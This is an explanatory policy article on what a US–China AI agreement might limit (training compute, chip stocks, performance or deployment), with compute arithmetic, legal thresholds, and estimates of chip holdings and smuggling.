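# Which measure of AI power a US–China agreement would limit

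## What would an agreement count, and why does the choice matter?

The companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models are based in the United States and China, and in September 2026 the two governments began a formal dialogue on AI's risks. An agreement to restrain AI would go further, and would need a quantity that both sides can count and a limit on it that neither may exceed. The four main candidates are the computation used to train a model, the number of AI chips a country holds, the performance of its best models, and the spread of AI use through its economy, state and armed forces.

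The gap between the two countries differs across these measures, so the choice of measure largely determines which country gives up more. It also determines how much the agreement would rely on guesswork. *6 Graphs That Show Where the U.S. Leads China on AI* (Ostrovsky, 2026) quotes the AI policy researcher Lennart Heim, who thinks the United States clearly leads on most metrics but adds that "the best metrics are the numbers we don't have."

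### From chips to use

To produce AI, a company buys chips, uses their computing time to train a model, and then sells or gives away access to the model. Each of the four measures applies to one part of this process.

Developers run AI models on specialised processors, and the leading maker of these is the American company Nvidia. Engineers rate a processor by how many floating-point operations (FLOP) it can perform per second. A FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, can perform about 10^15 (a thousand trillion) FLOP per second in the number format that developers commonly use for training. Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, so a processor half as fast as an H100 counts as 0.5. A country's chip stock is the total, in H100-equivalents, of all the AI chips that its firms and government own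 or control.

The conversion loses some information. Nvidia's later H200 has the same peak speed as the H100 but more and faster memory, so on speed alone it counts as one H100-equivalent, although it can answer users' questions considerably faster. This matters particularly for China because the H200 is the most advanced chip that Chinese buyers can purchase under licence, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in November 2026 (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A limit on the chips inside China's borders would also miss the computing power that Chinese companies can rent in data centres abroad.

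The next link is training, the process that gives a model its abilities. A language model starts as a very large set of numbers, its parameters, with more or less random values. The training program has the model predict the next piece of a text, compares the prediction with the real text, and adjusts the parameters so that the error shrinks. It does this over trillions of words. Training compute is the total number of operations that the whole process takes, and a simple product gives it:

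training compute = number of chips × peak speed × share of peak speed achieved × seconds of running time

Ten thousand H100s running at 40% of their peak speed for 90 days perform about 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Twenty thousand reach the same total in 45 days. A cap on training compute therefore would not limit how many chips a country owns, and a developer could partly get around a cap on chips by running them for longer. FLOP per second measures a chip's speed, while FLOP measures the amount of work done, so a treaty that confused the two would not set a usable limit.

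Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, told Ostrovsky that compute is arguably the biggest driver of AI progress. Chinese developers say they lack compute. Liang Wenfeng, the chief executive of the Chinese lab DeepSeek, said in July 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on shipments of advanced chips and had never been money.

Training ends with a finished model, and here the measure changes in kind. Evaluators give the model a set of tasks and score the results. They can then express the distance between two countries as a capability lag, the time between one country reaching a level of performance and the other reaching it. (The research organisation Epoch AI put the average Chinese lag at seven months, in the figures that Ostrovsky cites.) Performance does not follow from training compute alone, because developers keep finding better methods. Algorithmic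 efficiency is the performance they obtain from a given amount of compute. If a new method reaches the old result with half the operations, efficiency has doubled. Analysts combine the two factors into effective compute:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

A developer limited to 10^25 FLOP, but using methods four times as efficient as last year's, can build a model that would have needed 4 × 10^25 FLOP a year ago. A treaty can cap the amount of computation, but the efficiency gains consist of ideas and code, which inspectors have no obvious way to count.

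Chinese developers can also improve performance through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, one. Heim expects that the gap between American and Chinese models would be larger without it. If he is right, a limit that held back the best American models would also hold back, to some degree, the Chinese models that learn from them.

The last link is use. Running a trained model to answer a question or carry out a task is called inference. A single answer takes a tiny fraction of the arithmetic that training took, but a popular service answers hundreds of millions of people, often on the same kinds of chip used for training. Use is measured by diffusion, the spread of AI use through an economy, a state and its armed forces, which is the hardest of the four measures to put in a single figure. Chris Miller, a historian of the semiconductor industry,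 argued to Ostrovsky that revenue is the best metric of deployment, since people pay for what they find useful. That is sound for paid products, but revenue misses much of the use of open-weight models, whose parameters are published so that anyone with the hardware can run them without paying, and it is a poor guide to military use. Even the commercial figures are poor. Alibaba, one of the few Chinese developers to publish revenue, reports it for a cloud division that sells much else besides AI, so the figure is only an upper bound on the division's AI revenue.

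### Three ways to write a limit

After choosing a quantity, the parties still have to choose the form of the limit. A uniform ceiling sets the same absolute level for both countries. A proportional limit cuts or fixes both countries' holdings in a set ratio, and a freeze holds each country at its current level.

If a leader has 8 units of something and a follower has 2 (the numbers are invented), a uniform ceiling of 4 halves the leader's holdings and lets the follower double its own to match. A proportional cut of one half leaves them with 4 and 1, and a freeze leaves them with 8 and 2, so either way the leader keeps its four-to-one advantage.

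This is why one would expect a leader to favour a freeze and a follower to favour a ceiling, but the example is too simple in a few respects. One is that it leaves out growth. A freeze lets both sides keep what they have but stops them from adding more, so a follower that expected to grow faster than the leader loses more. China has some reason to see itself in that position. It has produced more energy than the United States since 2010, and Ostrovsky notes that this supply could become critical if China's stock of chips increased. A freeze on chips would keep China from using that advantage.

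The agreement also preserves only the ratio of the quantity it counts. If the follower in the example learns to get twice as much from its 2 units while the leader's methods don't improve, the ratio of effective compute falls from 4:1 to 2:1, even though both countries fully comply.

Performance fits the scheme badly. A proportional limit on capability has no clear meaning, because half of a test score does not correspond to half of an ability. A uniform ceiling, under which neither country may build a model that scores above a certain level, has a clear meaning, but it would end a lead that consists of time. The leader would stop at the ceiling, and the follower would catch up some months later (about seven, if the average lag reported by Epoch AI held). This would happen even if the ceiling were far above anything either country could build at the time of signing.

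### Why governments look at the ratio

A government might refuse an agreement that makes its own country safer only because the other side would gain more from it. International relations scholars debated this problem, known as relative gains, in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

Joseph Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation*, gave the realist position a compact form. Realists hold that states have no authority above them to enforce promises, and that today's partner may be tomorrow's enemy. Grieco wrote a state's utility from cooperation as

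U = V − k(W − V)

where V is the state's own payoff, W is the partner's payoff, and k stands for the state's sensitivity to the gap between them. He took k to be always above zero, and larger towards an adversary than towards an old ally. Suppose that a limit on AI is worth 4 to the leader, after subtracting what it gives up, and 9 to the follower. With k at 0.5 the leader's utility is 1.5, and it signs. With k at 1 the utility is −1, and it refuses an agreement that would have left it better off in absolute terms.

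Duncan Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, accepted that concerns about relative gains can block cooperation between two states but showed that they weaken quickly as the number of states grows. A state that does slightly worse than its partner in a deal still gains relative to every state outside it. This does little to ease the problem for a US–China agreement, because frontier AI is close to the two-state case, where Snidal found these concerns strongest.

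Robert Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, asked why states are sensitive to relative gains. In his model, states care only about their own payoffs, but they behave as if they cared about the gap when the losses from fighting are small enough that the side that gains more can later use its advantage to attack. When those losses are too large for force to be a real option, the same states cooperate. For AI, the question is whether, and how soon, one country could use a lead on a given measure to coerce the other. Bessent evidently thinks it could. He said in November, as AsiaOne reported, that American labs had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that were being used in cyberattacks.

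The measure and form of a limit determine the gap between V and W in Grieco's formula. The sensitivity to that gap, k, depends on the wider relationship, and the present state of the race does not help to lower it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, observed that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation. The US-funded broadcaster VOA reported his view that the modest results of the September summit may already be near the most that the relationship allows.

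### Where the talks stand

Those results were a dialogue and a communication channel. American and Chinese officials held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, during trade consultations in the United States, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. At the end of President Xi Jinping's subsequent state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue, with another round in November, and to open a channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The White House's account is the same in substance, but it uses President Donald Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", where Xinhua wrote "artificial intelligence".

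The White House did not define what counts as an incident for the channel, as Stan (2026) noted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other about them. That threshold would apply to events and would not limit what either country may build. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

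Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed on human involvement in any major military decision that uses AI. The understanding did not appear in any written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Xi did call more generally for AI to remain under human control, according to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent also said that the military understanding had nothing to do with competition, and the relative-gains argument supports him on this point. A rule that a person must approve a major military operation takes no chips or models from either side, and any loss of speed in battle would affect both.

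On 20 November Trump went further and announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". He did not say what they would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). He also told Fox News that both leaders wanted reasonable rules for safety (The Standard, *Trump says he and China's Xi want moderate AI rules*).

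The plans for the second round of the dialogue were narrower than the word "guardrails" suggests. Before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent spoke of sharing testing methods and creating a direct alert channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The two sides confirmed 27 November as the date, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

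None of these accounts, American or Chinese, mentions a numerical limit on compute, chips, model performance or deployment. The only quantity now restricted is China's supply of advanced chips, which Washington limits unilaterally. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened those rules and extended them to chips that Chinese customers use remotely in overseas data centres. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected. Any proposal to count chips would therefore start from restrictions that China already considers unfair. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* listed chips and export controls among the large disputes that the meeting left unresolved.

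### What the calls to slow down would slow

Pressure for something stronger has come from outside the talks. A July 2026 letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" and a September 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, both argued for pacing AI development. A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given date, so the letter's title suggests a limit on performance. But a government could also cap the compute used in the next training run, stop the purchase of chips, or delay the release of finished models, and each would leave a different balance between the two countries.

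Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, called on Congress in November to "pause advanced AI development with urgency" and to ban artificial superintelligence, VOA reported. She was responding to an essay by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, on the loss of human control. Neither demand includes a unit of measurement. The ban would need a performance test to determine which systems it covers, whereas the pause could halt training runs above some number of FLOP. Congress could also impose either one on American companies alone, in which case only the United States would lose relative position.

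## What would a cap on training compute limit?

The European Union, California and New York all specify an amount of training compute in their AI laws. A US–China agreement could use the same unit, but a cap would forbid training above a set amount, which none of those laws does. The cap's effect depends on what the parties count as part of a training run and on how large the two countries' runs already are.

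### Counting a run

A developer can work out the training compute of a language model before training starts, from two numbers in its own plans:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. (A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word.) The 6 is the approximate number of FLOP per parameter for each training token. Predicting a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much arithmetic, which adds another 4. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Kaplan and colleagues at the American developer OpenAI, made the rule standard.

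For a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token and is trained on 15 trillion tokens, the rule gives 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under 10^25. Training the same model on 17 trillion tokens would take slightly more than 10^25 FLOP. A developer facing a cap of 10^25 would know this when choosing how much data to use.

Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, which divides most of the parameters into groups, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. N therefore has to be the number of active parameters, meaning those used for each token. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI reported in *Kimi K2* (2025) that its model has 1 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active, and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. The rule puts that run at about 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP. Using the total number of parameters would give 9.3 × 10^25, about 31 times too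 much, so a treaty would need to specify that only active parameters count.

The rule is approximate because it leaves out some of the arithmetic a model uses to compare tokens with one another, which grows with the length of the text. An inspector could check the result against a count based on the number of chips, their speed and the hours they ran. The two counts would not match exactly, since chips repeat some calculations to save memory, but they should be close enough to expose a large misstatement.

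### What belongs in the count

The 6ND rule estimates the compute used in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers do much more work on a model before they release it, and they could expand any of that work the treaty didn't cover.

Developers can train a model further with reinforcement learning after pre-training. The model attempts tasks such as math or programming problems, a program scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. Both generating the attempts and learning from them take compute. Epoch AI puts DeepSeek-V3 at 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP and R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek built on it, at 4.0 × 10^24. Its estimate for Moonshot's reasoning model, Kimi K2 Thinking, is 4.2 × 10^24, about 40% more than the rule's estimate for pre-training Kimi K2. If a cap covered only pre-training, a developer could stop just below the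 limit and then use any amount of compute for reinforcement learning.

Synthetic data, meaning text that another model has written for training, creates a similar gap at an earlier stage. Writing a token takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter. In a hypothetical case, a model with 500 billion active parameters would use 10^25 FLOP to write 10 trillion tokens of worked solutions. If a cap of 10^25 FLOP didn't count that compute, a developer could use as much again to prepare better data, and would get a more capable model from a training run of the same size.

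Distillation is harder to deal with, because most of what the new model gains comes from a training run that is already over. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that around 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1 into a smaller model. A 32-billion-parameter version scored 94.3% on MATH, a set of competition problems, against 97.3% for R1. By the 6ND rule, training a model of that size on 4 billion tokens takes about 8 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly one five-thousandth of R1's own training compute. That figure excludes the smaller model's earlier pre-training. A single mathematics test also probably overstates how well distillation works. For a broad range of abilities, Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation reduces the compute needed several-fold, but less than tenfold.

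If the cap ignored the compute used to train the teacher model, developers could get the gains from distillation while adding little to their counted compute. Adding the teacher's whole training run to the student's total would put many ordinary models over the limit, and inspectors would have to establish where the training text came from. A cap on new training would also leave existing models in place, so an American company could distil from its own largest model, while a Chinese company would depend on whatever access American companies sold.

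Developers also distil from models that they train for the purpose. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, it trained nine teacher models for K3, each for a particular domain and intensity of reasoning, and then distilled them into one model. If a cap applied to each model separately, a developer could in principle use the maximum allowed compute on each of the nine teachers and again on the final model.

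Experiments and failed runs are probably the largest item that a count could miss. Epoch AI compared what the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai) spent on compute with the estimated cost of the models they released, and found that both spent much more on experiments than on final training runs. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, says in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that a developer wants to be certain its methods work before it commits to a long and expensive run. Much of the gain in algorithmic efficiency comes from experiments, so unlimited experiments would raise the capability of every run under the cap. But an experiment may serve several models or none, so the parties could include experiments only by limiting the total research compute of a company or country over some period. Such an agreement would be much closer to a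 limit on chips.

Even a complete count of training compute would leave out the compute used to run the model afterwards. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and up to a point it does better when it writes more, so a developer can improve a finished model's results by letting it reason for longer. A model with 100 billion active parameters uses about 2 × 10^16 FLOP to write 100,000 tokens of reasoning. The 9 × 10^24 FLOP used to train the model in the earlier example would be enough for 450 million answers of that length. Longer reasoning already makes training compute harder to estimate from outside. Epoch AI does not infer the training compute of reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 from their test scores, because extra compute at inference has raised those scores. Under a training cap, longer reasoning would benefit whichever country had more chips to spare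 for it.

### The thresholds now in law

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The developer may also argue that the model does not pose systemic risk. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 has a threshold of 10^26 operations. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish a safety framework and explain how they follow it. New York's RAISE Act has the same threshold and requires similar safety plans and incident reports.

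A developer may still train and sell a model above any of these thresholds, as long as the developer meets the duties. President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, also used 10^26 only to decide which companies had to report to the government.

Laws differ on what counts toward training compute. The recitals of the EU AI Act include pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. California's law counts the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material change, and does not mention synthetic data. If a threshold only triggers a reporting duty, this difference might mean some extra paperwork for a company, but under a prohibition it could determine whether a model is legal.

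The number of models above these thresholds has risen quickly. Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, was the first in Epoch AI's data to exceed 10^26 operations. Extrapolating from the trend, Epoch AI expected around 30 such models by the start of 2027.

### The largest known runs

Most of the public estimates come from Epoch AI. It calculates compute from the number of parameters and training tokens when the developer has published both. For some models, including GPT-4, it uses the chips and the length of the training run. When it has neither kind of information, it often infers compute from test scores, which is much less reliable. Epoch AI tested this method on models whose compute it knew and found an average error of a factor of 2.2, with a 90% range from 1.1 to 5.0. For Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, but the true figure was 7.9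 × 10^24, so the estimate wrongly put the model above the EU's threshold.

The table lists the largest American and Chinese training runs with published compute estimates, plus DeepSeek's V4-Pro. The V4-Pro figure comes from applying the 6ND rule to the 49 billion active parameters and more than 32 trillion tokens that DeepSeek reported in *Towards Highly Efficient Million-Token Context Intelligence* (2026).

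| Model | Developer | Country | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | xAI | US | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | Speculative |
| Grok 3 | xAI | US | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | Likely; another Epoch AI list has 4.6 × 10^26 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | US | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Speculative; probably between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | US | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | Speculative |
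| GLM-4-Plus | Zhipu AI | China | August 2024 | 3.6 × 10^25 | Low; inferred from test scores |
| Doubao-pro | ByteDance | China | 2024 | 2.5 × 10^25 | High; from parameters and tokens |
| Qwen3-Max | Alibaba | China | September 2025 | 1.5 × 10^25 | Speculative |
| GLM-4 | Zhipu AI | China | January 2024 | 1.2 × 10^25 | High; from parameters and tokens |
| Pangu Ultra | Huawei | China | April 2025 | 1.1 × 10^25 | High; from parameters and tokens |
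| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | China | 2026 | At least 9.4 × 10^24 | Pre-training only |

The American figures end in August 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) says in a note from May that data on closed frontier models are limited after early 2025. As of October 2026, there appears to be no published training-compute estimate for any closed frontier model from 2026, and Epoch AI's overview of its findings lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run.

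The largest American training run may have used far more compute than Grok 4's. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. A tenth of those, running at 40% of peak speed for 90 days, would perform about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as much as Grok 4's entire training. OpenAI could have done a run that large, but it may have chosen smaller ones. GPT-5 apparently took less than a fifth of the compute of Grok 3, and Transformer describes large developers investing heavily in better methods.

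Chinese developers publish more, so their recent runs are easier to estimate, though the published information is incomplete. Moonshot's model card for *Kimi K3* lists 104 billion active parameters. If Moonshot used 15.5 trillion tokens, as it did for Kimi K2, pre-training took 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, and reinforcement learning may well have brought the total above 10^25 FLOP.

### Whose models each ceiling would stop

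Published estimates suggest that a cap of 10^26 on both countries would at first constrain only American developers. It would have ruled out Grok 3, Grok 4 and perhaps Claude Opus 4, and presumably some of the unmeasured models of 2026. The largest Chinese run in the table used slightly more than a third of that limit.

A cap at 10^25 would start to affect China as well. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of models at or above that level, which predates Qwen3-Max, has 33 entries, of which 26 are American and four Chinese. Epoch could not confidently rule out another 22 models. One of the four Chinese entries, GLM-4-Plus, is uncertain, because its training compute would be only about 7 × 10^24 if the estimate were five times too high. Most of China's well-known open-weight models are below the cap. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pre-training compute alone is within about 6% of it, so whether reinforcement learning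 counts could determine whether the model exceeds the cap. At this level, China would have good reason to want a narrow definition of training compute, and the United States a broad one.

A cap of 10^24 FLOP would stop both countries from training anything like their current leading models. DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2 and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b each used three to five times that much. The largest American training run in the table used 500 times the cap, and the largest Chinese run used 36 times. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a prohibition at this level and accept that their agreement would give up the American lead.

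A freeze would instead preserve the American advantage. On the central estimates, the largest American training run used about 14 times as much compute as the largest Chinese one. If the estimate for GLM-4-Plus is much too high, Doubao-pro's was the largest Chinese run and the ratio is 20 to 1. These are outsiders' estimates, and the parties to a freeze would have to declare their real maximum. Each would have an incentive to overstate it, since a larger past run would mean a higher permanent allowance.

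The largest training runs have not always produced the best models. Epoch AI thinks Grok 3 and Grok 4 are probably inefficient for their size and guesses the same of Doubao-pro. A cap set just below the largest runs might therefore stop the least efficient developer in each country without limiting more capable rivals.

### Compute as a proxy for risk

Governments care about training compute because they expect it to help predict what a model can do, and hence the harm it could cause. Scher and Thiergart (2024) write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that the size of a pre-training run is "sometimes a proxy" for risk. They also expect that countries may need to look at post-training or inference in the future.

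Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made the fullest case for the measure in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). Compute correlates with capability, and a developer can estimate it before training begins, so a regulator can act before a dangerous model exists. It is a single number calculated from engineering records, so two competent auditors with the same records and definitions should get similar answers. A developer can't easily reduce it without losing some performance. The developer already needs the figure to budget for the run, so reporting it takes little extra effort. A capability test, by contrast, usually has to wait until at least part of the training is done, and its result depends on how hard the evaluators try to bring out what the model can do.

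Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab at the Canadian AI company Cohere, rejected this reasoning in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast to support a fixed number. She pointed to small models that outperform much larger ones from a year or so before. For example, Meta's Llama 3 8B, from 2024, outperformed Falcon 180B, an Emirati model from 2023. By the 6ND rule, the Llama model took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP to train and Falcon about 3.8 × 10^24. Better data, fine-tuning and extra computation at inference all raise performance without adding much to training compute. She recommended that governments that use thresholds anyway let them change over time and combine them with other indicators of risk.

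More recent evidence gives her argument considerable support. In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4 and Alibaba released a reasoning version of its open-weight Qwen3-235B. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used about a hundred times as much training compute (5.0 × 10^26 versus 4.8 × 10^24). On Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score and sets GPT-5 at 150, Grok 4 scored 147.4 and the Alibaba model 145.3, with overlapping margins of error. The scores may be close partly because of training aimed at the kinds of task that appear in tests. The compute estimate for Grok 4 is also speculative, although an error large enough to remove the gap in compute is very unlikely.

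Training compute still correlates with capability, as Heim and Koessler's argument requires. Epoch AI's method infers compute from test scores to within a factor of 2.2 on average, which it could not do if the two were unrelated. However, the method achieves this only by comparing models of roughly similar efficiency and excluding reasoning models. Compute seems to predict capability fairly well among developers who use similar methods at about the same time. It should predict less well when comparing American and Chinese developers, because they face very different chip shortages.

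Heim and Koessler also proposed using compute as a first filter to pick out models that deserve closer examination, which is more limited than a cap. They argued against using compute alone to decide what a developer must do about the risks. A filter's mistakes are fairly minor, because an inefficient model only goes through some unnecessary tests, and a regulator can separately examine a small model that worries it, as the EU act allows the Commission to do. A cap has no later review to correct its mistakes. A ceiling of 10^25 in force from the start of 2024 would have prevented xAI from training Grok 3, which scores 138.7 on the same index, but allowed Alibaba to train the Qwen3 model that scores 145.3. To correct for cases like this, the parties would have to add a performance test and agree on how to measure performance.

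## How unequal are the two chip stocks?

A limit on chips would restrict more than a cap on training runs would, because training, experiments and inference all use the same stock of chips. In every recent independent estimate, the American stock is several times larger than the Chinese one. But the estimates of China's share of the world total range from 5% to about 14%, and one Chinese figure that is still cited puts China ahead of the United States. These figures differ mostly because they count different chips.

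### Location and ownership

In October 2026, Epoch AI combined customs records of chips and servers crossing borders with data on domestic production to work out where the world's AI chips are. According to its *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself.

An earlier count by location, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), used public information on more than 500 systems and placed about 75% of their combined performance in the United States and 15% in China. This method misses systems that have not been described publicly. Staff at the US Federal Reserve (2026) used Epoch AI's data on AI supercomputers and treated the Chinese numbers as lower bounds, because coverage is limited and China's computing infrastructure is opaque.

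Counting by owner gives China a smaller share. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that their share had been falling. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned about 71%. Epoch AI converts chip vendors' reported revenue into numbers of chips, then divides the chips among buyers using company disclosures and analysts' estimates. Vendors book revenue when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a server assembler, so some of the chips counted were still weeks or months from operation.

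Adding what the ownership count leaves out can raise China's share from 5% to roughly 10%. Google's 5 million H100-equivalents are about a quarter of the world total, so the total is near 20 million and China's share is a little over 1 million. Smuggled chips add about 660,000, on Epoch AI's median estimate. The ownership count also omits every Chinese chipmaker except Huawei. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the Chinese technology policy newsletter ChinaTalk, puts the output of nine others, including Alibaba and Baidu, at about 200,000 H100-equivalents. Together these make a little over 1.9 million, or just under 10% of the world's stock. The customs count runs later into 2026, so its match with this total may be partly luck.

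ChinaTalk separately counted the chips that China could have obtained. It estimates 460,000 H100-equivalents from legal imports, 452,000 from smuggling, 904,000 from Chinese manufacturers and 1.03 million that Chinese companies rent abroad. The total is about 2.8 million, or 14% of the world's stock, with a 90% range from 1.8 to 4.8 million. A companion article estimated the total from the compute needed to train and serve Chinese models and also arrived at roughly 2.8 million. Without the rented chips, ChinaTalk's total is 1.8 million, close to the sum above.

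### What the Chinese figures count

*Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (Qian and Liu, 2025) reports that China has 39% of the world's "intelligent computing" capacity and the United States 31%. It cites a white paper by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank. The citation is dated 2024, but its link leads to CAICT's *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index* (2021), which has data for 2020.

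That white paper defines intelligent computing power as the computing power of AI accelerator chips. For each of the previous six years, CAICT multiplied the number of accelerators shipped by the average performance of that year's chips. It added up the results and converted the total to 32-bit arithmetic, a more precise number format than developers now generally use for AI. The world total for intelligent computing was 107 exaFLOP/s (one exaFLOP/s is 10^18 operations per second). China's total for all kinds of computing was 135 exaFLOP/s, and intelligent computing made up more than 40% of it, or at least 54 exaFLOP/s. That is about half of the world's intelligent computing, so the 39% probably comes from a later edition.

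The definition, whichever edition it comes from, explains part of the gap with Epoch AI. Six years of shipments include many weak and old chips, and the conversion to 32-bit arithmetic hides much of the advantage of newer ones. The stock in the 2021 edition also predates the American export controls of October 2022 and the construction boom that followed ChatGPT. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024, so chips from before 2021 can be only a small part of today's stock.

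China's government publishes a more recent figure, which agrees rather well with the outside estimates. China had 1.59 million petaFLOP/s of intelligent computing at the end of 2025, the second-largest amount in the world, according to *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026), on the website of CCPIT, a Chinese trade-promotion body. Xinhua's Chinese-language report specifies that the figure is for 16-bit arithmetic. An H100 performs about one petaFLOP/s (10^15 operations per second) in that format, so the official stock is about 1.6 million H100-equivalents.

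The official figures look less reliable when compared over time. In late August 2025 the head of China's National Data Administration gave a total of 780,000 petaFLOP/s, according to Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity ranks second globally* (2025). For the stock to have doubled in the next four months, as the official figures imply, China would have had to add about 800,000 H100-equivalents, nearly as much as Huawei expects to make in all of 2026. It seems more likely that officials changed what they counted. The government's own monitoring system covered only 857,000 petaFLOP/s in December, slightly more than half of the declared total, according to Gao's *我国建成高质量数据集超10万个,规模超890PB* (2025).

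| Estimate | What it counts | US share | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, customs-based | Compute by location, since 2022 | 72% | About 10% |
| *Trends in AI Supercomputers* | Known large systems by location, early 2025 | About 75% | 15% |
| Epoch AI, ownership | Chips by owner, end of 2025, without smuggled chips | At least 71% | Just over 5% |
| ChinaTalk | Chips in China plus chips rented abroad | No estimate | About 14% |
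| Qian and Liu, citing CAICT | "Intelligent computing" capacity | 31% | 39% |

### Estimating the smuggled chips

Smugglers don't report their sales, so researchers infer the total from cases that prosecutors and journalists have uncovered. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) makes two separate estimates, one from chips that went missing outside China and one from the grey market inside it.

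Epoch AI's diversion estimate starts with allegations from 2024 and 2025 covering about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for almost nine-tenths of that total. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips through a front company. In the other, Bloomberg's reporting suggests that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, has tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centres than it imported. Epoch AI lowers the total because courts have not yet tested most of the allegations and some of the chips may never have reached China. It then raises the total to account for undetected smuggling. The median estimate is about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

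This estimate depends almost entirely on the detection rate. Epoch AI assumes that investigators and reporters have found about a quarter of all diverted chips, but it considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible. A 10% rate implies eight times as much smuggling as an 80% rate. The one-quarter assumption is based partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may resemble chip smuggling only loosely.

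The resale estimate multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes between 38 and 150 dealers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. Epoch AI then raises the result somewhat to account for buyers who arrange their own smuggling, which gives a median of about 700,000 chips.

Epoch AI averages simulated results from the two methods, which gives a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025, about a third of China's total. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. Averaging narrows this range because the two methods' errors partly cancel. The real uncertainty could be greater if both methods err in the same direction.

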